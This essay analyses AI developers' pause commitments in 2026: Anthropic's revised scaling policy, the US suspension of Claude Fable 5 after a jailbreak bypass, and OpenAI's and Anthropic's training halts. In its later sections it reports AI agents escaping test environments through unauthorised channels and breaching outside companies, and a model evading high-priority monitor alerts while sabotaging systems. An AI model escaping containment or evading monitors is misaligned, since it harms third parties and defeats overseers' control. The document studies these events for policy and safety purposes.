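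### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic mainly argues that the world's safety depends on what all developers do. It says that if one paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, one of the two people who judge whether Anthropic must delay, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

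Tests had also become harder to interpret. Two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but reported that confidently ruling out that level of ability was "becoming increasingly difficult". It had to rely on more subjective judgments than it wanted, so it could expect more false pauses under the old rule-out standard. In version 3.0, Anthropic stopped listing the exact controls that future models would need and asked for a convincing argument about risk instead.

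Governments might have solved the competitive problem by binding every developer, but they had not done so. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In version 3.0, Anthropic says it would prefer third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. Until such a system exists, Anthropic recommends the strictest safeguards to the industry but does not promise to follow them alone.

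These reasons support different parts of the change. Unreliable tests are a reason to make the standard of evidence more flexible, but they don't explain why the duty to pause should depend on rivals, because a model is just as hard to test whether or not a competitor is close behind. Only the argument about a lone pause supports the lead clause, and it holds only if competitors are less careful. The clause doesn't require Anthropic to check whether they are. If a close rival is equally careful but hasn't published enough to prove it, neither clause applies, and two companies that would both have stopped may both continue.

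Dario Amodei, the chief executive, later went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He believes that careful developers can build it safely and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He doesn't mention a lead over competitors as a condition for stopping, but he also doesn't specify what evidence would change his mind.

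### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust. The abandoned commitments he lists include one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, argued for the new version and took "significant responsibility" for it. In his post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he replies that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily think the company had committed to pausing even if others didn't, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

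Readers disagreed about what the earlier promise had meant. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* pointed to Karnofsky's primer, in which a developer delays "if needed" until its safeguards are ready. The commenter accepted that this wasn't an explicit promise to pause alone, but found it strange to read in an unstated exception for cases where rivals don't pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review for the research organisation GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund also describe the old policy as a commitment to pause, and they call the new version the most significant update so far.

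Anthropic's own account supports the critics on this point. In version 3.0, Anthropic describes the previous policy as a commitment to reduce risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Karnofsky is right that Anthropic had kept the power to change the policy, but competitors, regulators and employees now have less reason to rely on its next commitment.

Critics can also object to the timing. Anthropic admits that the situation it fears, a lone pause that leaves careless developers in front, "has not yet arisen", so it removed the promise before it had been tested. The best defence, which also supports advance commitments in general, is that if Anthropic believed it shouldn't keep the promise, changing the text in February was more honest than breaking the promise when the time came.

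Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, was less surprised. In a comment reproduced in the discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, and asked people to remember that he had been right to call it empty. A reader asked where he had said so in advance. The history does not fully support either view, because the old policy led Anthropic to build the ASL-3 safeguards, but the company never had to choose between following it and launching a model it couldn't make safe.

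### Similar clauses at other companies

OpenAI had adopted a competitor clause ten months earlier. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

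OpenAI's clause is harder to use than Anthropic's because it depends on what a rival has already done, while Anthropic's lead clause depends on a forecast of what rivals will soon do. If OpenAI is unsure about a competitor, its requirements stay in place, whereas the same uncertainty releases Anthropic from its duty to delay. OpenAI's clause can still let standards fall a long way, because safeguards "more protective" than those of a rival with almost none may still be weak.

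Google DeepMind took a position close to Anthropic's new one in version 2.0 of its framework, published in February 2025. The company described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that it might not adopt them unless others did too. Meta's duty to halt also depends on other developers, because of its "uniquely enable" condition. Before 2026 Anthropic had been unusual in promising to halt whatever its rivals did, and version 3.0 of its policy brought it closer to the rest of the industry.

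A pause condition that looks reasonable for one company can fail when several adopt it. If two developers are equally advanced and each will pause only while it is ahead, neither has to pause, however dangerous their models are. The matching clause can avoid this problem, but only if both developers can show each other strong evidence of their safety.

### Reports and goals in place of a halt

In place of the unconditional pause, Anthropic promised to disclose more. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which covers all its publicly released models and some it uses only internally. In the report, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If it relies on that comparison, it must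 describe the competitors' abilities and safeguards, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The change may lead staff to report findings more candidly, because they have less reason to explain away a bad result if the company can publish it and carry on. But a bad result also has less effect. Anthropic has to explain its decision to continue, and outsiders who find the explanation weak cannot stop the company.

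Outside reviewers could make a weak explanation harder to defend. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with anyone there, and they see the report almost unredacted. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, but it can launch a model without waiting for them. Review is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that an outside researcher couldn't judge its conclusions. Since version 3.2, from April 2026, the Trust can also demand a review, and it must approve the reviewers. In July Anthropic narrowed access inside the company. It must now share the complete report with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff who have regular clearance, as it had previously promised.

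Anthropic intends the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates, to create the pressure that the threat of a halt once did. It calls these public goals and "not hard commitments". One goal was to find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran from April to September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic had expressed only moderate confidence that it would succeed, so the goal was not trivial. But the company set the goal and graded the result itself, and missing the date would not have delayed any model.

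### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, was an early test of the new approach. Amodei described the delay in October 2026 when replying to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had accused the company of caring mainly about winning the race to superintelligence. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei cited the four-month wait to defend his "race to the top", the strategy of leading the industry to raise its standards.

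According to a Chinese report on the exchange, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚* (2026), Anthropic had trained a Mythos-class model by February, but its safeguards against use in cyberattacks were not ready. Anthropic gave access to a few partners, who used the model to strengthen their defences, and opened it to the public in June once the safeguards were in place. Anthropic probably gave up a considerable part of its several-month lead. Amodei said the wait gave many companies time to prepare for AI that is good at hacking.

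The policy did not require this delay, because Version 3.0 has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic's choice to delay is therefore evidence of its judgment in 2026, not of what its rules would require. The delay also did not apply to internal use of Mythos, which began on 24 February, the day the new policy took effect. Some participants in a forum discussion, *joanv's shortform*, found the timing suspicious. One asked whether the old policy would have forbidden this internal use. Another pointed out that if Anthropic had wanted to keep Mythos out of its first Risk Report, it could have started using the model a day later.

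OpenAI suggested a less flattering reason for the delay. Gupta's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?* reports that OpenAI, in a memo to investors, cited an analyst's view that Anthropic may have limited the release because it lacked the computing power to serve more customers. OpenAI put its own capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts and Anthropic's at 1.4. The memo is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives, because OpenAI is a competitor and was trying to impress investors. This explanation and Amodei's could both be true, but if Anthropic was short of computing power, it gave up less revenue by delaying than his account implies, because it could not have sold as much access in those months anyway.

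According to Amodei, Anthropic was months ahead when it decided to wait, so the delay shortened its lead but did not put a less careful developer in front. The new policy would face a harder case if Anthropic had a model as worrying as Mythos and a rival only weeks behind. Anthropic would then be free to pause but would no longer have promised to.

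## The US government's suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 under export-control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. This was not a pre-committed pause, because the government had published no rule on when a model with strong hacking abilities must come off the market, and Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. The models were therefore already offline when officials and the company had to argue about the trigger, the evidence and the conditions for resuming.

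### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in their own software.

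*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes relations between Anthropic and the government as already poor. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". In the spring, officials approved a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

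On Thursday 11 June, during a call with White House officials about something else, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The officials referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, and by 10 pm Anthropic had taken both models offline.

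Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, in the United States or abroad. The requirement applied "until further notice" and carried criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans.

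### What Amazon found, and who vouches for it

The letter did not make clear what the danger was. News Times, which carried Bloomberg's report, wrote that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he cited possible use of the models by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Both reports can be right if he named a legal category of danger without giving the facts behind it.

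Anthropic gave the fullest public account of the Amazon report in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after the dispute was over. In it, Anthropic reported that the researchers got the model to identify a number of software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company concluded that the technique had not unlocked any of the hacking ability that set Mythos apart.

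Officials described a much more serious problem. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the stronger model's full cyber abilities. If that is right, Fable 5's filters had failed to do what they were mainly built for, and Anthropic's comparison with weaker models did not address the problem.

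Anthropic is the only source for that comparison. It is also the only source for the claims that the government had offered only verbal evidence, that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, and that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, agreed that Anthropic's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had a strong reason to play down the finding. But it named the models it had tested, so Amazon or the government could have repeated the tests and disputed the results. Amazon would not discuss the details. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it probably did not want to exaggerate the flaw.

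The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to help. Sacks said that Dario Amodei had declined to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and a senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had led to the controls. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials demanded in the first call that the company take the model down but gave no details, and that the company never refused to fix anything. These accounts are closer than they sound, because nobody can repair an unspecified flaw in 90 minutes, and a company that wanted to keep its model online would have had to refuse the demand. But Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon had promptly told Anthropic about the bypass, so the company may have known more than the officials told it.

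### Whether a narrow bypass justifies a recall

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, objected to both the standard and the facts. The company argued that one narrow bypass could not justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It said every safeguard in the industry has similar weaknesses, so the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

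The argument is strong if the mere existence of a bypass triggered the suspension. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a serious bypass, one that unlocks its most dangerous abilities. Suppose also that testers find a minor bypass 95 percent of the time if the model has a serious one, and 80 percent of the time if it doesn't. Finding a minor bypass then raises the chance of a serious one only from 10 to about 12 percent, because testers also find minor bypasses in most models that have no serious one.

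However, Anthropic had told the public that Fable 5's safeguards were much more effective than those of any earlier model. If they were good enough that testers would find a minor bypass only 20 percent of the time when no serious one existed, finding a minor bypass would raise the chance that a serious one existed to about 35 percent. The company cannot easily claim both that its safeguards were exceptional and that an early failure was routine. It did warn at launch that people would find narrow bypasses, which helps its case, and thousands of hours of prior testing had found no universal bypass.

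The government's case is stronger if the trigger was what the model can do once its filter is bypassed. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards, so if those safeguards fail, the public has access to Mythos 5's abilities. Bypassing a weaker model's filter would matter much less. This standard would halt only releases of models with comparable hacking abilities, so Anthropic's warning about the whole industry would go too far.

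Officials could also argue that they could reverse the order but not a cyberattack on a bank or a power grid. A brief halt for more tests needs less evidence than a long one, with a threshold of only about 1.6 percent in the earlier example. But by that reasoning the government should have delayed the launch of Fable 5, since the assumed chance of a serious bypass was already 10 percent. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested the model and approved its release. If so, officials needed to explain what new evidence the Amazon report provided, and a minor bypass provided little.

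The order also did more harm than the word "reversible" implies. In an open letter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, more than a hundred technology and security executives complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". They were well placed to judge that loss, but less able to judge their further claim that no real risk justified it. The loss was greatest with Mythos 5, whose users were repairing software and had no need to get around a filter. Nobody had reported a bypass of that model. Concern about the foreign organisations on the Glasswing list would explain why Lutnick included Mythos 5, but officials did not give that as the reason.

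A third defence is that the government had classified evidence, perhaps that a foreign intelligence service was already trying to misuse the model. Outsiders can't rule this out. An unnamed official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, possibly within weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). That explanation fits a specific threat better than it fits a faulty filter. But classified evidence can still be scrutinised. Four House members from both parties offered to hear the case in a classified meeting, and the government could have shown its evidence to a judge or to Anthropic staff with security clearances.

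Some people sympathetic to the government thought the company had handled it badly. A column in Lawfare suggested that if officials ask a developer to reassess its guardrails, it should "just say yes". That would have been prudent, but it would also make the standard of evidence irrelevant, because a company that always agrees to withdraw a model on request lets the government stop the model without presenting any evidence.

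### Export controls as a power to stop

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell an individual company that it needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it had not previously used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes the method as familiar but the breadth of the order as unprecedented.

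Under export law's "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as sending it to that person's country. But Anthropic's customers don't receive the model. They send it questions over the internet and get answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software. In January the House passed a bill to extend them to such use. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that under the department's 2016 rules, merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it.

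Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, argues the opposite, that export controls have always applied to intangible technology and software, and that an advanced AI model is just the sort of civilian and military capability they exist to govern. Rozenshtein suggests a more detailed argument, that information needed to develop a controlled item can itself be controlled technology, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might count as an export. He considers the government's authority plausible on its face. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the weakness is that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not identify any such answers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

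Whether the law allowed the suspension hardly mattered for the first weeks. Anthropic faced criminal penalties and complied within five hours, while the first lawsuit that the Harvard Law Review essay mentions came eleven days later, from the company Legion Legaltech. An official who can impose a halt immediately has the power to stop a model in practice, even if a court later finds the halt unlawful.

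Authority over the suspension was also unusually concentrated. The Treasury, the White House and the National Security Agency were involved, but Lutnick both signed the order and decided when to relax it. No independent body reviewed the evidence beforehand, and Anthropic had no hearing. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), the four House members asked what "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" the department had applied, whether other companies' models had the same abilities, and who in the administration could restore access.

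The need for speed is a fair reason to let one official act alone. If criminals had been using a serious bypass on 12 June, a hearing would have taken too long. But Lutnick's order had no expiry date. If it had lapsed after a week unless a second body renewed it, he could have stopped the model just as quickly, and he would have had to show that body his evidence to keep the order in force.

Because the government had published no threshold, nobody could tell whether the suspension was a safety measure or a reprisal. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the suspension order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. This does not prove that officials acted out of spite, and Amazon's report was real. But officials could have answered the suspicion much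 better with a rule adopted before the launch and applied to every developer. The closest thing to such a rule was an executive order of 2 June, which set up voluntary cooperation between companies and the government on releases, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Sources told Fox Business that officials had warned Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the executive order's first test case, but the warning did not specify the standard for judging the model.

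### How the suspension ended

Since Lutnick had stated no resumption condition, Anthropic had to work one out from what different officials said.

| Date | Source of the condition | What would end, or did end, the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Unnamed official, to Axios | The government strengthens its own security |
| 13 June | Sacks, in a public post | Anthropic repairs the bypass |
| By 18 June | Officials, in press accounts that Herrera and Nolan summarise | Anthropic builds guardrails that nobody can bypass |
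| 26 June | Lutnick's second letter | "Appropriate safeguards" for certain trusted partners |
| 30 June | Lutnick's final letter | Anthropic agrees to "proactively detect and address security risks" |

Anthropic could do nothing to meet the first condition, and many security experts think no developer can meet the third. Only Sacks's condition was a task that the company could finish and demonstrate, but he was an adviser, and another official had signed the order. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* quotes him as saying that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". Anthropic sent senior engineers to Washington, but by the following Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse.

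On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a group of American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes Lutnick's finding that suitable safeguards were in place. The exemption covered those organizations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, whom the order had shut out of the models the company needed to repair. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5 even though it had fewer safeguards, which makes sense if officials worried more about who had access than about the bypass.

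Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own count, blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and Anthropic did not say how much more often. Users had already complained that Fable 5 refused too many requests.

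The filter's 99 percent success rate is less reassuring against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 63 percent of the time. Anthropic says what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring might catch someone who tried that often. The filter was also built for one technique, so its success rate is little evidence of how well it would block others. The repair was more than adequate if the Amazon finding was minor, as Anthropic maintains, but a filter for a single technique would have been weak grounds for putting the model back on sale if the finding had given access to the full abilities of Mythos.

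Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department, particularly about access by foreign nationals. Foreign nationals could use Fable 5 again from 1 July, although the order had formally been about them.

### Government testing and a scale for bypasses

Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to any future model that substantially advances abilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release. It will tell officials about significant bypasses, let them test the repairs, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a comment by the law firm Spencer Fane, argues that the terms of the settlement still need careful scrutiny.

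Earlier testing would not by itself have prevented the dispute. Government testers had examined Fable 5 before the launch, and three days later their colleagues demanded its withdrawal. The new promises don't specify which results should delay a release, or whether officials who clear a model may later reverse that decision on the same evidence. In the last week of June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. OpenAI complied without an order, perhaps because the one against Anthropic had shown what could happen if it refused.

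The most useful product of the affair may be a common way to rate bypasses, which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Raters score four things:

- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available;
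- how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on;
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker could discover or obtain it.

Raters add up the scores to get a provisional level. They may raise it, for example if nobody can repair the bypass soon, but they may not lower it. If the bypass gives an attacker nothing new, the rating stays at CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, weaker models did everything Fable 5 had done, so the finding would presumably be rated CJS-0. By the officials' account, it would be rated near the top of the scale. If they had used the scale, the two sides would at least have had to argue about what the bypass let people do that they couldn't do before, which a test could answer.

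The draft measures danger relative to whatever else is available. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that could have been tricked into finding it then would have received a high rating, but one that finds it today gets a zero, since every scanner can detect it. This makes sense for a flaw that people have had years to repair. It makes less sense if a careless rival has released a model that gives the same dangerous help, because the rating would fall even though the danger to the public had not.

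Anthropic promises to start work on temporary fixes as soon as it confirms a bypass of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks. It does not say what severity level would trigger the withdrawal of a model, how certain the rating must be, or who decides if Anthropic rates a bypass CJS-1 and the Commerce Department rates it CJS-4.

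## The training halts of summer 2026 and the release of GPT-6 Astra

Less than three weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5, OpenAI began halting some of its work without an official order. Its AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) had broken into another company's systems. Anthropic disclosed similar breaches and also halted some work. In early September, between two of its halts, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at the highest danger level in its framework. The table lists OpenAI's halts in order.

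| When | What OpenAI stopped | Trigger | Stated condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| From July | Research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet | The attack on Hugging Face | Each job meets tighter controls |
| Two weeks, over by 18 August | Some training of its latest models intended for release | The attack, and early signs of Astra's hacking ability | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
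| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | More evidence of alignment |
| From 7 August | Internal work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability | The work meets the rules |
| From late September | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | An agent got past network restrictions on 20 September | OpenAI is confident in its additional safeguards |
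| By 28 September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests | None reported |

### The Hugging Face attack as a trigger

On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July and Hugging Face's disclosure of it to 16 July. In a summary of the report, OpenAI says it was testing the agents' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. The agents communicated through unauthorised channels, got onto the internet through weaknesses in shared infrastructure, and entered outside systems. An internal research model was mainly responsible.

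OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company restored limited code execution fairly quickly and then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed more changes first.

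An incident is much stronger evidence than a test score, because once agents have broken out, nobody has to estimate whether they could. But an incident can trigger a pause only after the harm has begun, and only if someone notices. OpenAI didn't find out that its own agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended, and by then the victim had already disclosed it publicly.

The attack showed that OpenAI's test environment was weak and that its models would exploit the weakness. OpenAI could repair the environment and check the repair, so it had a workable condition for resuming each job. It is much harder to tell when a model has stopped being willing to attack outsiders.

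### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI's framework has two danger levels for hacking. A model is High if it can, for example, develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions, as OpenAI explained when it began planning as though every new model might reach that level. It first treated a model as High in February 2026. A model is Critical if it can do either of two things:

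- find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels, in many well-protected critical systems, without human help;
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a broad goal.

On the evening of 6 August, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability in Astra, which was still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and encrypted weights. Work that met them could continue. OpenAI applied the rule-out standard, since it restricted the work without having shown that Astra was Critical.

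On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the pause was a response to the July incident, while OpenAI cited both the incident and the early evidence about Astra. OpenAI announced the pause only afterwards, so outsiders could not check it while it was happening.

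OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company intended to run smaller-scale training and tests first to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", where alignment means that a model behaves as its developers intend. Ten days later it restarted the run. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* (2026) that new safety and security requirements were now in place. It reported encouraging alignment tests of Astra, but not what the smaller runs had shown or how much evidence it had required. By that account, the hold had also been for future versions of Astra, so it did not mainly delay the model that OpenAI was about to release.

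OpenAI's posts attribute all these decisions to "we" and don't name the person or committee responsible. The restart was also easy to miss. In mid-September, The Indian Express still described the largest run as reportedly on hold.

### What the framework required

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model rated High, such as ChatGPT agent, needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified those safeguards. The first version of the framework already set separate thresholds for deployment and further training, which Mowshowitz praised in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*.

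In August, OpenAI went further than this promise in one respect by acting before it had concluded that Astra was Critical. But it never stopped all development of Astra, and the promise may not have required it to. If a halt lasts until OpenAI has specified safeguards, OpenAI can end it as soon as it finishes writing the specification. In August it announced the new requirements and the pause together, so work that already complied never had to stop.

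The two-week pause is harder to trace to the framework because it was partly a response to an incident, and the framework is built around levels of ability. OpenAI acknowledged that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and promised to revise the document to cover training and deployment together. It still used the High and Critical levels to classify two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, when it released them on 22 September.

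### The thirty-minute rule

The most complete pre-committed pause that OpenAI announced that summer applies to individual jobs. Automated monitors watch its more capable models during training and testing. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

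This is a rule-out standard with a deadline. OpenAI can use this standard because pausing one job does little harm. If a real breach would be 999 times as bad as an unnecessary interruption, the formula for a worthwhile pause sets the threshold at a 0.1 percent probability of a breach, and few alarms will seem less likely than that to be real. Pausing a job also doesn't require anyone to persuade the chief executive to cancel a launch. However, the monitoring takes a lot of computing power, equal to roughly 20 percent of what the monitored work uses.

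The rule does nothing if the monitors miss a breach or rate it as minor. OpenAI's testers instructed Astra to sabotage a copy of the company's internal systems and hide what it was doing. Astra sometimes avoided the highest-priority alert, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report OpenAI published with the model.

### Anthropic's halts

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, in incidents going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Anthropic stopped its external hacking evaluations and, for several weeks, paused the kinds of reinforcement learning it considered riskier, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The pause covered only part of its training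 (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

Anthropic's scaling policy, which had no threshold for cyberattacks, did not clearly require any of this. Both companies stopped at about the same time without having agreed to.

These halts are evidence that companies can pause briefly despite competition, but they are weaker evidence that either company would accept a long pause. Each company had a specific fault to repair and a practical reason to repair it before running more agents in the same environment. A model that kept escaping would also have exposed the company to lawsuits and lost customers, so C, the cost of an unnecessary pause, was low compared with the company's own share of the possible loss.

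### The evidence that Astra was Critical

By 1 September OpenAI believed that Astra had Critical ability, which it had earlier been unable to rule out. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but some of those flaws may have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after that data ended. Astra succeeded on 31.5 percent of attempts, compared with 5.5 percent for GPT-6 Sol, a later and smaller model.

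The most direct evidence came from tests in which experts gave Astra a broad goal and supervised it without helping. The model took 29 hours to compromise a version of a widely used browser that lacked some of its normal protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's makers.

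In independent tests by Irregular, a security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI designated Astra Critical on evidence from one browser and one operating system, which might not have been enough if it had demanded proof that the model could break into "many" hardened systems. A company that wants to err on the side of caution should make the designation on such evidence. The designation still allowed a release if OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient, which it had already done when it announced the designation.

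### The release

OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to get access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. It also warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

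The Safety Advisory Group used an internal report to advise that the safeguards were sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership made the release decision. The safety committee that can halt a release evidently did not use its veto.

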